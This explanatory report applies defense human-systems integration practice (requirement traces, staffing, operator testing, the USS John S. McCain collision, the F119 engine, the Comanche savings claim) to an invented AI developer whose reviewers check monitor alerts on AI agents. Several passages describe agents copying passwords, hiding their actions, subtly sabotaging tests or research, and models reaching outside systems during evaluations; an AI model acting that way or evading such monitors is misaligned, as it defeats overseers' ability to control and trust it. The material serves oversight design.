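| Human engineering test plan and report | The contractor | How testers will check the requirement, and what they found |
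| HSI report | The contractor | Current problems and progress toward meeting the requirements |

The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering tells managers to have the human-systems integration (HSI) plan in place before full development and to include HSI risks with the program's other risks. The contractor's HSI plan does not replace its plans for safety, training or human engineering, according to EverySpec's *Human Systems Integration Program Plan (HSIPP)* (2011).

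The design approach document connects the task analysis to the equipment. EverySpec's *Human Engineering Design Approach Document* (2012) explains that buyers use it to judge how far the operator's equipment meets human-performance requirements. GlobalSpec's *Human Engineering Design Approach Document* says the design rationale must include findings from the task analysis. EverySpec's *Human Engineering Test Plan* (1998) describes the next document, the test plan, which proposes tests of people, equipment and software together. The HSI report shows buyers the current state of the work, including risks and compliance with requirements, according to NPFC's *Human Systems Integration Report* (2019), a listing from a Navy publications office.

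The Department of Defense notes that buyers receive these records only if the contract lists each one, and that they may apply all or only part of the standard. A buyer who omits the test report to save money may therefore lose the last record in the chain. Under the Aerospace Corporation's *Human Factors Engineering*, a checklist for space programs, reviewers must confirm that the contractor has produced six such records. They must also confirm that the contract contains a complete and traceable set of requirements, including the number of operators and enough time for them to review information and make decisions.

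Subcontractors supply much of a weapon and may never see the original analysis. The military standard makes the prime contractor responsible for the whole system's compliance and requires it to pass the relevant human requirements to its suppliers, which is called flow-down. If the invented developer buys its review tool from another company, the contract should state how quickly the tool must open a full session and how long that session might be. The contract should also require the supplier to report changes to the tool, since an update could invalidate an earlier test.

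Flow-down might have helped Anthropic in 2026, when models that were supposed to have no internet access reached real companies' systems during evaluations built by an outside partner. A contract could have required the partner to prove that the test environment was disconnected, though Anthropic would still have needed someone to check the proof.

### One requirement traced from hazard to test

The table sets out one full row of the invented team's trace, turned on its side so that it is easier to read.

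| Part of the row | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Source hazard | An agent copies passwords, and a reviewer closes the alert as normal work |
| Critical task | Judge an alert, then close or escalate it |
| Requirement | Reviewers escalate at least 90 percent of seeded serious cases within 60 minutes, and no more than 2 percent of harmless alerts, at 800 alerts a day |
| Design features | Software pauses the session after a severe alert; the review tool opens the full session within 10 seconds |
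| Staffing assumption | An average of 400 alerts a day at 15 minutes each; 25 reviewers on duty, with trained engineers in reserve for busier days |
| Test | Seeded cases on randomly chosen shifts at 800 alerts a day, selected by someone outside the team |
| Owner | The head of the review team; the head of agent deployment owns the forecast of sessions |
| Status | Passed with the current model, monitor and review tool |

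Each row also needs a number so that the staffing plan and the test report can refer to the same requirement. SAE's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), an industry standard for defense contractors, numbers every "shall" statement, mainly to help programs choose which statements apply to them.

The status entry lists the versions the team tested. If the entry were just "passed", a reader a year later might assume the result still held after engineers had replaced all three.

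### When the model changes

Suppose the developer gives its agents a new model. Staff find it more useful, so sessions double to 4 million a day. The agents also take on longer tasks and produce longer outputs, so an average review now takes 20 minutes. The monitor still flags one session in 5,000, or 800 a day.

| Part of the row | What no longer holds | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
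| Source hazard | The analysis assumed shorter tasks | Look for new ways the agents could cause harm |
| Critical task | Reviews take 20 minutes, not 15 | Repeat the timing trial |
| Requirement | 800 alerts is now an ordinary day | Set a new rate for busy days |
| Design features | Engineers tested the pause and the review tool with the old model | Test both with the new model's longest sessions |
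| Staffing assumption | Reviews take 267 hours a day, not 100 | Redo the forecast and the queue simulation |
| Test | The seeded cases come from shorter sessions | Write new cases and repeat the full test |
| Status | The pass applies to the old model | Mark the row as open |

The staffing link breaks most visibly. At the same utilization, the developer needs 67 people on duty instead of 25, and 94 employees instead of 35, before allowing for leave and training.

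The break in the requirement is easier to miss. Its writers fixed the rate at 800 alerts a day to prevent gaming, but 800 is now the average, so reviewers could pass the old test without being ready for a busy day. A careful reader would notice the problem from the rationale, which records why the writers chose 800. Restoring the original margin means testing at 1,600 alerts a day, which would take 533 hours to review. Allowing false escalations on 2 percent of those alerts would also mean about 32 a day, enough to fill two shifts for the incident responders.

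The developer should retest the monitor first. The reviewers' 90 percent threshold is based on the monitor flagging 60 percent of harmful sessions, a figure that came from shorter sessions. If the monitor now flags only 50 percent, reviewers would have to judge every flagged session correctly to catch half of the harmful ones. An expensive test of the reviewers against the old threshold would be of little use until the developer knows the monitor's current rate.

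Some test results still hold after the change. For example, a drill that checks whether reviewers can reach a senior manager at night doesn't depend on the model, so the developer need not repeat it. Without the trace, the developer would have to repeat every test or guess which ones the change affected.

### Where the links break down

Contractors often have to produce documents for a particular review, and they may be tempted to stop updating them once the program has passed. The Office of the Under Secretary wants analyses to stay current with the design, but somebody has to notice when they go out of date. Even the Pentagon's references have lagged behind its rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) refers readers to an enclosure of an older instruction for more on HSI risks, and the 2019 description of the HSI report cites an enclosure with the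 same number. The department issued a separate HSI instruction, 5000.95, in 2022, yet NPFC still lists the 2019 description as current. A new contractor might not know to look for the right rule, though an experienced one could probably find it.

PPI's *Human Engineering Systems Analysis Report* says contractors should document every assumption about who will maintain a system and where. But documented assumptions still cause trouble when nobody is responsible for keeping them true. For instance, the Zumwalt destroyer's small crew depended on future budgets for maintenance contractors, and the ship's designers didn't control those budgets.

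The Office of the Under Secretary asks HSI specialists to check that the staffing reported at milestone reviews matches the rosters and budgets when the system enters service. It also warns that specialists in separate teams may make significant changes without realizing how those changes affect other teams' work. NASA wants the program manager to identify who is responsible for HSI. Naming someone helps, but an HSI specialist at the hypothetical developer would not decide how many sessions the company runs. The person who makes that decision should be responsible for the assumption about session numbers and should have to tell the review team before changing it.

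Software can also change faster than people update its documents. The Department of Defense requires contractors to review human engineering whenever they review an engineering change proposal, which works when a change is formally proposed. But an engineer at an AI company may adjust a monitor's sensitivity in an afternoon without writing a proposal, and a rule like this would not trigger a review.

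The invented developer could instead reopen the row when, for example, alerts average more than 440 a day for a week, the average review takes longer than 17 minutes, or anyone changes the model, the monitor or the review tool. Software can track all of these, but it can't easily track whether reviewers are still judging cases correctly, so the developer would also need to test reviewers regularly with seeded cases.

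### Links in digital engineering models

Some engineers try to keep the links current by putting requirements and designs in one digital model, often in SysML, a language for describing a system's parts and how they relate. *Digital Requirements Engineering with an INCOSE-Derived SysML Meta-Model* (2024), a paper from Colorado State University, explains that ordinary requirements tools have poor access to such models. Engineers therefore copy parts of the design into the requirements tool, and the copies lack the connections the model would provide.

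The paper extends SysML so that engineers can write structured requirements inside the system model, which makes it easier to link each requirement to the parts it concerns. Early results suggest that this may quickly improve how engineers word requirements. Routinely managing requirements remains difficult, however, because the modeling software does not support or automate it well, so people still do much of the work of maintaining the links.

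People are also harder to model than equipment. *Evolving Role of the Human for Digital Engineering Transformation* (DeLuca, 2024) presents the Pentagon's plans to include HSI in its connected engineering data. DeLuca, whose office oversees the department's HSI work, lists a lack of digital data for modeling human behavior among the remaining challenges. A program might therefore connect a detailed model of a radar to rough assumptions about its operator.

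An AI developer has an advantage here because its systems already record sessions, alerts and review times, and fairly ordinary software could connect those records to the trace. It would be harder to make sure that somebody acts when the software reports a broken link.

### A targeting AI in the Pentagon's software pathway

A link must be recorded in a document before it can go out of date. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software would produce such documents for an AI system. The paper studied the software acquisition pathway, in which a program first plans its work and then develops and releases software in short cycles.

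The researchers imagined a program to buy an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. A human operator makes the final decision, and the system has to run near the fighting, where communications are unreliable. For comparison, they imagined a program to buy a conventional system that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes for planners to check. They took both programs through the planning phase, using about 20 policies and guides, including the HSI instruction.

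Lugo and Davis compared the two programs in five areas, which they chose from ten candidates. For each area, they asked whether the rules gave the program team something definite to do. They rated coverage "explicit" if the rules set a direct duty, decision trigger or required content, "partial" if the guidance was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was no meaningful guidance.

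| Area | Rating for the targeting AI | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content for records of where training data came from or how well people labeled it |
| Testing | Explicit | The required test strategy, combined with separate AI guidance, covers the AI's variable behavior |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and software |
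| Management after fielding | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review gate dedicated to it |

The Pentagon's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy cover accountability, limits on use and the ability to override or disengage an AI system. But the software pathway does not require an oversight plan, and its main instruction does not require anyone to verify, before development begins, that people can oversee the system. A program could therefore field a targeting AI without documented limits on its use or a working means of override, unless its own staff added them.

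Because of the traceability gap, a team investigating why the AI recommended the wrong target might be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack on the code, corrupted training data or a compromised model. The missing triggers also matter in the doubled-sessions example, because a team could treat a substantial model change as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs.

Lugo and Davis found the same rules generally sufficient for the flight-planning program. Planners can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather data, whereas the targeting operator has to recognize when an AI system is working outside the conditions it can handle. This comparison suggests that the gaps come from applying software rules to AI, although two invented programs can't show how widely that holds.

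They recommend a separate branch for AI within the software pathway. Its required documents would include an annex on training data, a record of what went into each release, provisions for human oversight, and triggers for retraining, rollback and renewed approval.

One researcher, the member of the pair with experience in defense acquisition, assigned the ratings, so there is no measure of whether another expert would agree. The top rating for testing is debatable because its AI-specific advice, like the advice on oversight, comes from supplementary guidance. Unlike oversight, however, testing has a required document, the test strategy, in which every program can include that advice. The discussion of oversight relies on the responsible-AI documents and does not examine the HSI instruction in detail. A program that wrote a strong human-performance requirement into its HSI plan might close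 part of the gap.

Lugo and Davis studied only planning and did not examine any real programs, so they cannot say how often program offices fill these gaps themselves. Their list of documents dates from November 2025, before the department's latest changes to its acquisition rules.

An AI developer could repeat the exercise on its own rules with little effort. It would choose one planned model, list the documents that staff must complete before using the model internally, and check whether any one of them must include the reviewers' requirement, staffing and test results. If none does, the developer is relying on someone to remember them.

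## Testing whether people can do the job

The trace for the invented alert-review team ends with a test of its reviewers. If the developer ran that test only the day before the agents started work, it would discover any problems after it had finished the review tool and hired the staff. To find problems earlier, defense programs run a series of tests that starts with specialists looking at drawings and ends with ordinary troops using the equipment.

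Some of these tests are for verification, which means checking that a system meets a stated requirement. Others are for validation, which means checking that people can do the real job with the finished system. A system can pass verification but fail validation. In the invented example, the reviewers could meet their requirement to correctly escalate 90 percent of seeded cases even if the monitor missed most of the harmful sessions.

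### From expert review to operational test

| Test | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Specialists compare the design with the task analysis and with design guidelines | A specialist notices that the review screen does not show what the agent has access to |
| Mock-up | Likely users try a rough version, and designers revise it | Reviewers click through a fake screen and cannot find the stop button |
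| Simulation with people | Users do whole tasks in a realistic copy of the system | Reviewers work through a recorded day of alerts at twice the normal rate |
| Developmental test | Testers measure the working system against its requirements | Reviewers judge seeded cases with the real tool |
| Operational test | Ordinary users do the real job under realistic conditions | The night shift handles a surge, with the usual handovers and interruptions |

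Early tests are cheap, and designers can act on the results immediately. The Aerospace Corporation tells reviewers of space programs to make sure contractors use prototypes and structured user reviews, in conditions as realistic as possible, before any formal test. Idaho National Laboratory recommends that nuclear plants verify and validate a new control room throughout its design. But early tests can miss problems, because experts can only compare a design with what is already known about good design, and people trying out a mock-up are not tired, hurried or responsible for the result.

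Section 5.3 of the military standard MIL-STD-46855A sets out what the formal tests must include. People must perform the mission, or a simulation of it if that is not feasible, and the test must cover the critical tasks. Participants must represent the intended users in aptitude, skill and experience, and should preferably come from the user population. Testers measure people's performance, compare it with what is required, and apply criteria for accepting or rejecting the system. The plan must also cover emergencies and degraded modes, in which part of the system has failed.

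The standard then requires an analysis of every failure. Specialists must determine whether the equipment failed on its own, whether it was poorly suited to its users, or whether someone made a mistake. When a person makes an error in a critical task, the contractor must find out why, identify any design feature or procedure that contributed substantially, and propose a correction. Suppose a reviewer closes an alert about copied passwords because the relevant command was buried under 400 lines of routine output. The review tool should be corrected, because warning the reviewer would do little good.

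### Validating a nuclear control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives more detailed guidance on such tests in NUREG-0711, its guide to reviewing human factors work at nuclear plants. Under the guide, a company with a new control room should test the crew, displays, procedures and equipment together, usually in a simulator. The NRC calls this integrated system validation. The simulator should include even the displays that the test does not need, because they can affect how people use the others. Information should arrive with the same delays as in the plant.

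Much of the guidance is meant to stop a company from fooling itself. The testers must not have worked on the design, though they can have the same employer as the designers. The participants should be licensed operators, not engineers or instructors, and the company should not pick crews known for good performance or people who took part in earlier tests. It should train the participants much as it will train real operators, continuing until their performance stops improving, but it should not train them on the test scenarios.

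The company must also state in advance which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain errors. It must give the source of each measure's criterion, which could be an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing system, the record of many older systems, or experts' judgment. If the crew fails a pass/fail measure, the company must resolve the problem before the NRC's reviewers will accept the design.

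Even a careful simulation can make a design look better than it is. People may perform better because they know they are being watched, or may try to give the testers the result they seem to want. The NRC therefore wants companies to allow a margin of error and record how the test differed from real operations. One difference it cites is that people in a simulator face no conflict between safety and production. The hypothetical reviewers would face that conflict whenever they had to stop a session that a colleague needed to meet a deadline.

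NuScale, which designs small reactors, went through this process to show that six licensed operators could run 12 reactors from one control room. NuScale estimated that the ordinary staffing rule would have required 30. In August 2016, two crews each completed three scenarios chosen for their high workload and risk, and the NRC audited one of the two weeks of testing, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

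NuScale later ran the full validation with three crews and 12 scenarios, after nine weeks of classes and ten weeks in the simulator (Tovar and Bowman, 2020, *Operating Crew Performance with Advanced Technologies*). The NRC staff's safety evaluation concluded that the results supported NuScale's original division of work between operators and automation, which the company did not have to change.

An AI developer could most usefully copy the separate staffing test, in which NuScale checked whether six people were enough while it could still have added a seventh. The full validation is less conclusive than it might appear because, if all three crews ran all 12 scenarios, the 36 results came from only three groups of people. The crews' training also included a week of practice scenarios in the style of the validation, which may have made them more comfortable with the test than a new crew would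 be with an emergency. The NRC gives no minimum number of crews in its section on validation, but it tells the company to document its statistical and logical reasons for believing that performance will be acceptable.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

The US Navy tested less carefully when it replaced the traditional steering controls on its destroyers with touchscreens. The USS John S. McCain received the new system in 2016. On 21 August 2017, the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

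The captain did not trust the new system because it had raised more than 60 steering faults that month, most of them false alarms, according to a report by Miller, Rose and colleagues for the news organization ProPublica. He preferred to run it in backup manual mode, which he believed gave the crew more direct control. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at two stations both had to act before steering passed from one to the other. In backup manual mode, either station could take control alone, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. It was not clear to the captain that his choice of mode had removed the safeguard of requiring both stations to act.

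As the ship entered heavy traffic, he saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed. He ordered another sailor to take over the speed from the neighboring station, the lee helm. While the crew were transferring the throttles, someone accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman turned the wheel, saw no response and reported that he had lost steering.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the steering was working the whole time (*Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, 2019). The sailor at the next station had control of the steering without knowing it. Each man's screen named the station in control, but only in a small box of green text slightly larger than the type in an ordinary document.

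The transfer also separated the two throttles, which had been moving together. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept pushing, and the ship swung left toward the tanker. The throttles stayed mismatched for more than a minute, although displays showing the mismatch were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge. Sailors at a third steering station, near the stern, then took control and briefly turned the rudder left too. The ships collided 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's report.

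Pressing one button could have restored the bridge crew's control of the steering and would probably have prevented the collision, according to the NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker, a boating magazine. The helmsman thought the button would send control to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped that step of the emergency procedure because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. Both explanations come from Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a blog digest of the Navy and NTSB reports.

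The NTSB named the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. Sailors could qualify to steer without showing that they could do it. The sailor at the lee helm and the supervisor beside him were on loan from a cruiser that did not have the system. Soule adds that the 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous day.

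The NTSB also found that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy placed more of the blame on the crew. Its spokesman told ProPublica there was "no single cause" and cited human error made worse by complacency and overconfidence. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the sailors did make mistakes, but people who had never had to demonstrate a transfer were likely to make mistakes when performing one.

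Before the accident, the Navy had little basis for knowing whether sailors could use the controls. The US Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017) found that contractors had delivered safety-critical equipment without effective reviews of how people would operate it. The leading human factors experts at the Navy's center in Dahlgren had not taken part in specific reviews of the bridge system. Most of the sailors interviewed avoided the touchscreen throttle, which they considered unusable. An admiral later said that no particular specification covered bridge design, so testers may have had no requirement to test against.

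A routine trial might have missed the problem, because destroyers had used versions of the system since 2011 without a major accident. To catch it, testers would have had to stage a transfer of speed control in backup mode, with newly qualified and tired sailors, in simulated traffic. They would also have had to let the sailors make a mistake and see whether they could recover from it. The military standard's provisions on critical tasks and degraded modes should lead to this kind of test. The Navy's review concluded that if thorough human testing of such controls is too expensive or slow, the Navy should not modernize them.

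The same review compares the McCain with a submarine. When a submarine gets new tactical systems, its crew receives a list of the qualifications the installation cancels and a plan for earning them again. The McCain's crew received long but ambiguous guidance three months before installation, which left out training for the enlisted sailors who steer. An AI developer could adopt the submarine rule with almost no expense or effort. Reviewers would lose their qualification when a new model or review tool was introduced, until they passed a test with it.

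### What the Navy changed

After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It planned to put physical throttles on every destroyer that had the touchscreen system, starting in the summer of 2020, according to *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (USNI News, 2019). Miller and colleagues reported that refitting 32 existing destroyers would take until the mid-2020s. The NTSB also recommended that destroyers use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, and that sailors demonstrate a transfer of control before they qualify.

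Sailors moved between ships with different controls, a problem that new throttles could not solve. By 2018, cruisers and destroyers had at least 23 variants of the bridge system, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Fleet Needs Common Bridge Navigation System*. The Navy has since begun installing common steering software. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) describes how the first destroyer crew to receive it trained beforehand in a full copy of the bridge on land, where instructors can simulate faults. An HSI engineer from Dahlgren helped design the software, and the Navy collected the crew's opinions.

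That order of events is much better than the McCain's, but the article is the Navy's own publicity and gives no error rates. Sailors who like a new system may still press the wrong button, so the Navy would need to count mistakes as well as collect opinions.

### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose reviewers must correctly escalate at least 90 percent of seeded serious cases within 60 minutes, and they do so in ten out of ten test cases. A team with a true success rate of only 90 percent would get this result about a third of the time, so ten out of ten is weak evidence that the team meets the requirement.

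To find a better number, assume that each case is an independent trial. The chance that a team with a true detection rate of 90 percent catches *n* cases in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.9ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the developer wants this chance to be no more than 5 percent:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The developer therefore needs 29 cases with no misses. To allow one miss, it must add the chance of missing exactly one case, *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The total first falls below 5 percent at 46 cases. To show 99 percent detection, the objective in the invented requirement, the developer replaces 0.9 with 0.99 and needs 299 cases with no misses.

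These tests are hard to pass, even for good teams. The table shows how often teams with different true detection rates would pass.

| Seeded cases | Misses allowed | Team that catches 90% passes | Team that catches 95% passes | Team that catches 99% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |

A team that catches 95 percent of serious cases is well above the threshold but would fail the 29-case test about three times in four. The developer could reasonably use more cases. With about 300, and a correspondingly higher limit on misses, that team would pass more than nine times in ten.

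The developer has to choose the number of cases and permitted misses before the test begins. If it plans on 29 cases but extends the test to 46 after one miss, a team that catches 90 percent of cases has about a 7 percent chance of passing at either 29 or 46. If the developer can keep extending or repeating the test until the team passes, a pass is very weak evidence that the team can do the job.

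### A test for the invented team

The developer sets the test at 61 cases and allows two misses. A case that a reviewer escalates after 61 minutes is a miss. Someone outside the review team selects the cases and spreads them over 12 randomly chosen eight-hour shifts, including nights and weekends.

The requirement applies at 800 alerts a day, but an ordinary day has 400. The testers therefore add 1,600 alerts over the 12 shifts: the 61 serious cases and 1,539 old alerts that earlier investigation showed to be harmless. The harmless alerts also let the testers check the limit on false escalations. If reviewers escalate at most 21 of the 1,539, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that reviewers escalate no more than 2 percent of harmless alerts.

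Reviewing the added alerts takes about 400 hours, or 80 reviewer shifts at 5 hours of review each. The regular team cannot keep up with that load, so the developer has to call in its reserve engineers as it would in a real surge. If they arrive late or have forgotten how to use the tool, the developer should record the consequences. A few additional people need to watch the real alerts during the test so that a dangerous session does not wait behind an artificial one. Incident responders also need a quick way to check whether an escalated case is artificial before they shut down a working service.

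After the test, the developer examines every miss, even if the team passed. The case may have waited too long in the queue, or the screen may have left out the evidence. The reviewer may have seen the evidence and misjudged it, or recognized the danger but hesitated to escalate. These causes need different corrections, and the developer should test each correction with new cases, because reviewers will remember the old ones.

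A separate exercise should test how people respond when something goes wrong. The testers could switch off the monitor for an hour, or slow down the review tool, and see whether anyone notices and halts new sessions. They could also have an agent run a harmful task in an isolated environment and follow it from the monitor's first chance to flag it until somebody stops it and warns those affected. This would show whether the monitor misses the task, which seeded alerts can't do because testers put them straight into the reviewers' queue.

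### Why a pass can prove less than it seems to

The calculation assumed independent cases, but cases that go to the same few reviewers are not independent. Suppose four-fifths of the reviewers catch every serious case and the rest catch only half, so the team's average is 90 percent. If 29 cases go to 29 different reviewers, the team has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing without a miss. If all 29 go to three randomly chosen reviewers, there is about a 50 percent chance that all three catch every case. The team would then pass, but the developer would have learned only that those three people are good at the job. The software that assigns alerts should therefore give nobody more than two of the 61 cases.

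The cases reviewers are tested on should differ in the type of harm, the length of the session and how well the agent hides what it is doing. If reviewers see twenty-nine versions of an agent copying passwords, the developer learns whether they can recognize password theft, but little about whether they would notice an agent quietly weakening a test.

Reviewers may also recognize a seeded case because it has an odd file name, involves a project nobody has heard of, or is far more dramatic than ordinary cases. A reviewer who suspects a test will read more carefully, so the score will overstate how well the team does in routine work. Testers can build cases from real sessions and deliver them through the normal queue. Afterwards, they can ask reviewers to guess which alerts were seeded. If the guesses are much better than chance, the developer should give the result less weight.

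The frequency of seeded serious cases is harder to disguise. In this test, they make up nearly 2 percent of the alerts. In actual use, serious sessions might turn up once a month, and people are worse at spotting what they rarely see. The developer can partly correct for this by seeding a few cases on ordinary days throughout the year. It has already budgeted time for twenty a day, which would produce 299 results in 15 days but make seeded cases almost 5 percent of the queue. One a day would be more realistic but would take about ten months, and the model would probably change in that time.

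The difficulty of the cases may matter more than any of this. Gaube and colleagues point out that catching an AI system's errors depends on both the overseer's ability and how detectable the errors are. They cite earlier research in which overseers missed inaccurate outputs or introduced errors of their own. The reviewers in the invented example have 15 minutes, and even 90 minutes was too short for the auditors of sabotaged AI safety research.

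Both findings come from tasks that differ from alert review. A reviewer usually starts with a warning that points to something suspicious, which should make the job easier than auditing a whole research project. A developer could raise or lower its overall score by changing the mix of obvious and subtle cases, so it should report the results for each kind separately. If reviewers catch 98 percent of password thefts and 30 percent of subtle sabotage, an average would hide that they miss most of the subtle sabotage. The developer could give possible sabotage cases to specialists with several days to spend on each, or restrict what the agents can change without a second, independent check.

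## Whether human-systems integration has improved weapons programs

There is good evidence that HSI has improved particular designs. The evidence that it keeps whole programs on budget, or saves as much money as its advocates claim, is far weaker, and much of it comes from people with a professional stake in HSI. This matters to a developer thinking of copying the defense process, because analysts, mock-ups, simulations and repeated tests cost money.

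### Cost and schedule

In *Human Systems Engineering and Program Success*, Algarín (2016) looked for a link between HSI and success in 16 major programs, including the F-22 and F-35 fighters and the Zumwalt destroyer. She collected 546 program documents and calculated the percentage of words in each that related to HSI. She then used other sources to check the programs for six kinds of trouble, such as missed schedules and cost overruns.

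Because each kind of trouble was recorded as a yes or a no, Algarín used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with some other quantity. Her equation for missed schedules is:

log-odds of a schedule breach = 0.06 − 0.74 × (percentage of words about manpower, personnel and training)

Each additional percentage point of such words roughly halves the odds of a breach (an odds ratio of about 0.48). Four of the six models were statistically significant, although Algarín used a lenient 10 percent level instead of the usual 5 percent. The table compares the accuracy of each of these four models in classifying documents with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

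| Outcome | Words linked to less trouble | Words linked to more trouble | Model correct | Constant guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule breach | Manpower, personnel and training | None | 71% | 71% |
| Total program over budget | Manpower, personnel and training | None | 70% | 68% |
| Rise in cost per unit | Manpower, personnel and training | None | 80% | 79% |
| Spending above the yearly budget request | Human factors, habitability and survivability | Manpower, personnel and training; environment, safety and health | 77% | 74% |

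The models' predictions are barely better than guessing the same outcome every time. The schedule model correctly identified only 5 of the 146 documents linked to a breach. Words about manpower and training were also associated with less trouble on three measures and more on the fourth. Algarín acknowledges the models' low predictive power but concludes that the study supports the idea that HSI brings some benefit.

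Counting words is also a poor way to measure what a program did. Algarín's list includes "performance", "operational", "manager", "pilot" and "secure", so a sentence about an engine's performance counts as HSI. A program can write about manpower at length and still get the number wrong, as the Navy did with the Zumwalt's crew. Trouble in a program could also cause a low share of HSI words rather than result from it, because the program may fill its reports with explanations of cost and delay, which leaves a smaller share for training.

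The effective sample is also smaller than the number of documents. The analysis treats each document as a separate case, but 71 of them come from the F-22 alone, and documents from the same program tend to have similar outcomes. The published equations contain no term for a document's date, so they can't be used to test Algarín's claim that early attention to HSI matters most. The Army's HSI office was the study's main funder.

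### The F119 engine

In Algarín's data, 51 of the 71 F-22 documents are linked to some breach of cost, schedule or performance. Yet the aircraft's engine, the F119, is one of the best-documented HSI successes, so a program can evidently do HSI well on a major component and still have such breaches.

*The F119 Engine* (Liu, Valerdi and colleagues, 2010) describes how Pratt & Whitney designed the F119. The F-15's engine had performed well but failed often, and by 1983 logistics took more than half of the Air Force's budget. The Air Force therefore asked for an engine that was reliable and easy to maintain. Pratt & Whitney sent its engineers to Air Force maintenance shops, where mechanics showed them badly designed tools, unclear manuals and "one-person" jobs that took two people.

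The chief engineer, Frank Gillette, presented these lessons to every engineer on the project and set rules for the design:

- Mechanics should need only five hand tools to service the whole engine.
- They should be able to reach any part that they replace on the flight line without first removing another.
- They should be able to take out each of these parts with one tool within 20 minutes.
- They should be able to work in protective clothing, whether they are short women or tall men.

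Gillette also made the rules hard to ignore. Every drawing of a part had to list the tools needed to service it. The company built several full-scale mock-ups for over $2 million each, compared with about $7 million for a real engine, and engineers had to remove the parts by hand. If one part blocked another, the team responsible had to redesign it. The engineers also got rid of lockwire (wire that stops fasteners from working loose), color-coded the wiring and built in diagnostic equipment.

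The finished engine needed five double-ended tools and one other. Some people count these as 11 tools, but Pietryga (2018), in *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, a presentation from the Air Force Research Laboratory, counts six, compared with about 150 for an F-15 engine. The reduction is large and easy to verify on either count.

Liu and colleagues do not report how long repairs took in squadrons, how many mistakes mechanics made or how often the engine was available. They had hoped to work out what the HSI effort cost, but Pratt & Whitney either had not kept the records or could not find them. The case therefore shows that the design improved, but not whether the improvement was worth the cost.

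The competition for the contract offers a rough comparison. The Air Force chose Pratt & Whitney's F119 even though General Electric's rival engine also met the maintenance requirements and flew faster. Pratt & Whitney had put more effort into maintenance, but it had also run about 50 percent more hours of tests, avoided a risky new technology and presented a management plan that the Air Force liked. Because of these other differences, nobody can tell how much of the F119's success came from HSI.

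Liu and colleagues chose the F119 because it was a success, and they relied mainly on interviews with Pratt & Whitney's own engineers. They had funding from the Air Force's HSI office, whose director was a coauthor. They acknowledge that the company never had a formal HSI group, and the Air Force did not formally establish its HSI office until 2007, long after the main design work. The case is therefore better evidence for visits to mechanics, firm rules and mock-ups than for the formal process the Pentagon now requires.

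### The savings claimed for the Comanche

The largest savings claim concerns the Comanche, a scout and attack helicopter. *Human Factors Integration* (Booher, 1997) reported that attention to the helicopter's users would save the Army $3.29 billion over 20 years and prevent 91 deaths and 116 disabling injuries. *Army's MANPRINT Puts Humans on Par With Technology* (Garamone, 1998) reported that officials were still repeating the financial estimate a year later, and identified Booher as a former director of the Army's MANPRINT office.

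The figure comes from three analysts at The Analytic Sciences Corporation, Minninger, Skonieczny and Yawn, rather than from Booher. They calculated it in 1995 from records kept by the Army's program office and the manufacturer, Boeing-Sikorsky.

The Army never received any of these savings. In February 2004 its leaders decided to cancel the Comanche because a review had found more urgent needs elsewhere in Army aviation (Rhem, *Army Leaders Recommend Canceling Comanche Helicopter Program*, 2004). By then the program had cost about $8 billion and production had not begun (Government Executive, *Army cancels Comanche helicopter program*, 2004).

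The cancellation does not prove that HSI failed, since a helicopter can suit its crew perfectly and still not be what the Army needs most. But the Comanche program was unstable despite a strong HSI effort. The Department of Defense's inspector general described a history of funding problems, changing requirements and technology issues that had led to a fifth restructuring.

The savings estimate was doubtful long before the cancellation. About four-fifths of it, $2.67 billion, came from manpower, so it depended heavily on how much maintenance the helicopter would need. The analysts used the Army's published planning figures for the older helicopters, but for the Comanche they used the Army's requirement of 2.6 hours of maintenance per hour of flight, which no Comanche had yet been shown to meet.

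GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1992) reported that a Pentagon cost-analysis group had already made an independent estimate of 9.0 hours. The Army's figures for the helicopters the Comanche would replace were 10.22 hours for the Cobra and 3.49 for the Kiowa. If the group was right, the Comanche would have needed almost as much maintenance as the Cobra and about two and a half times as much as the Kiowa. The group's estimate was also a projection, based on the weight of the electronics in other Army helicopters with an allowance for better technology, so nobody knows the true value. GAO judged that the Comanche was unlikely to achieve 2.6 hours.

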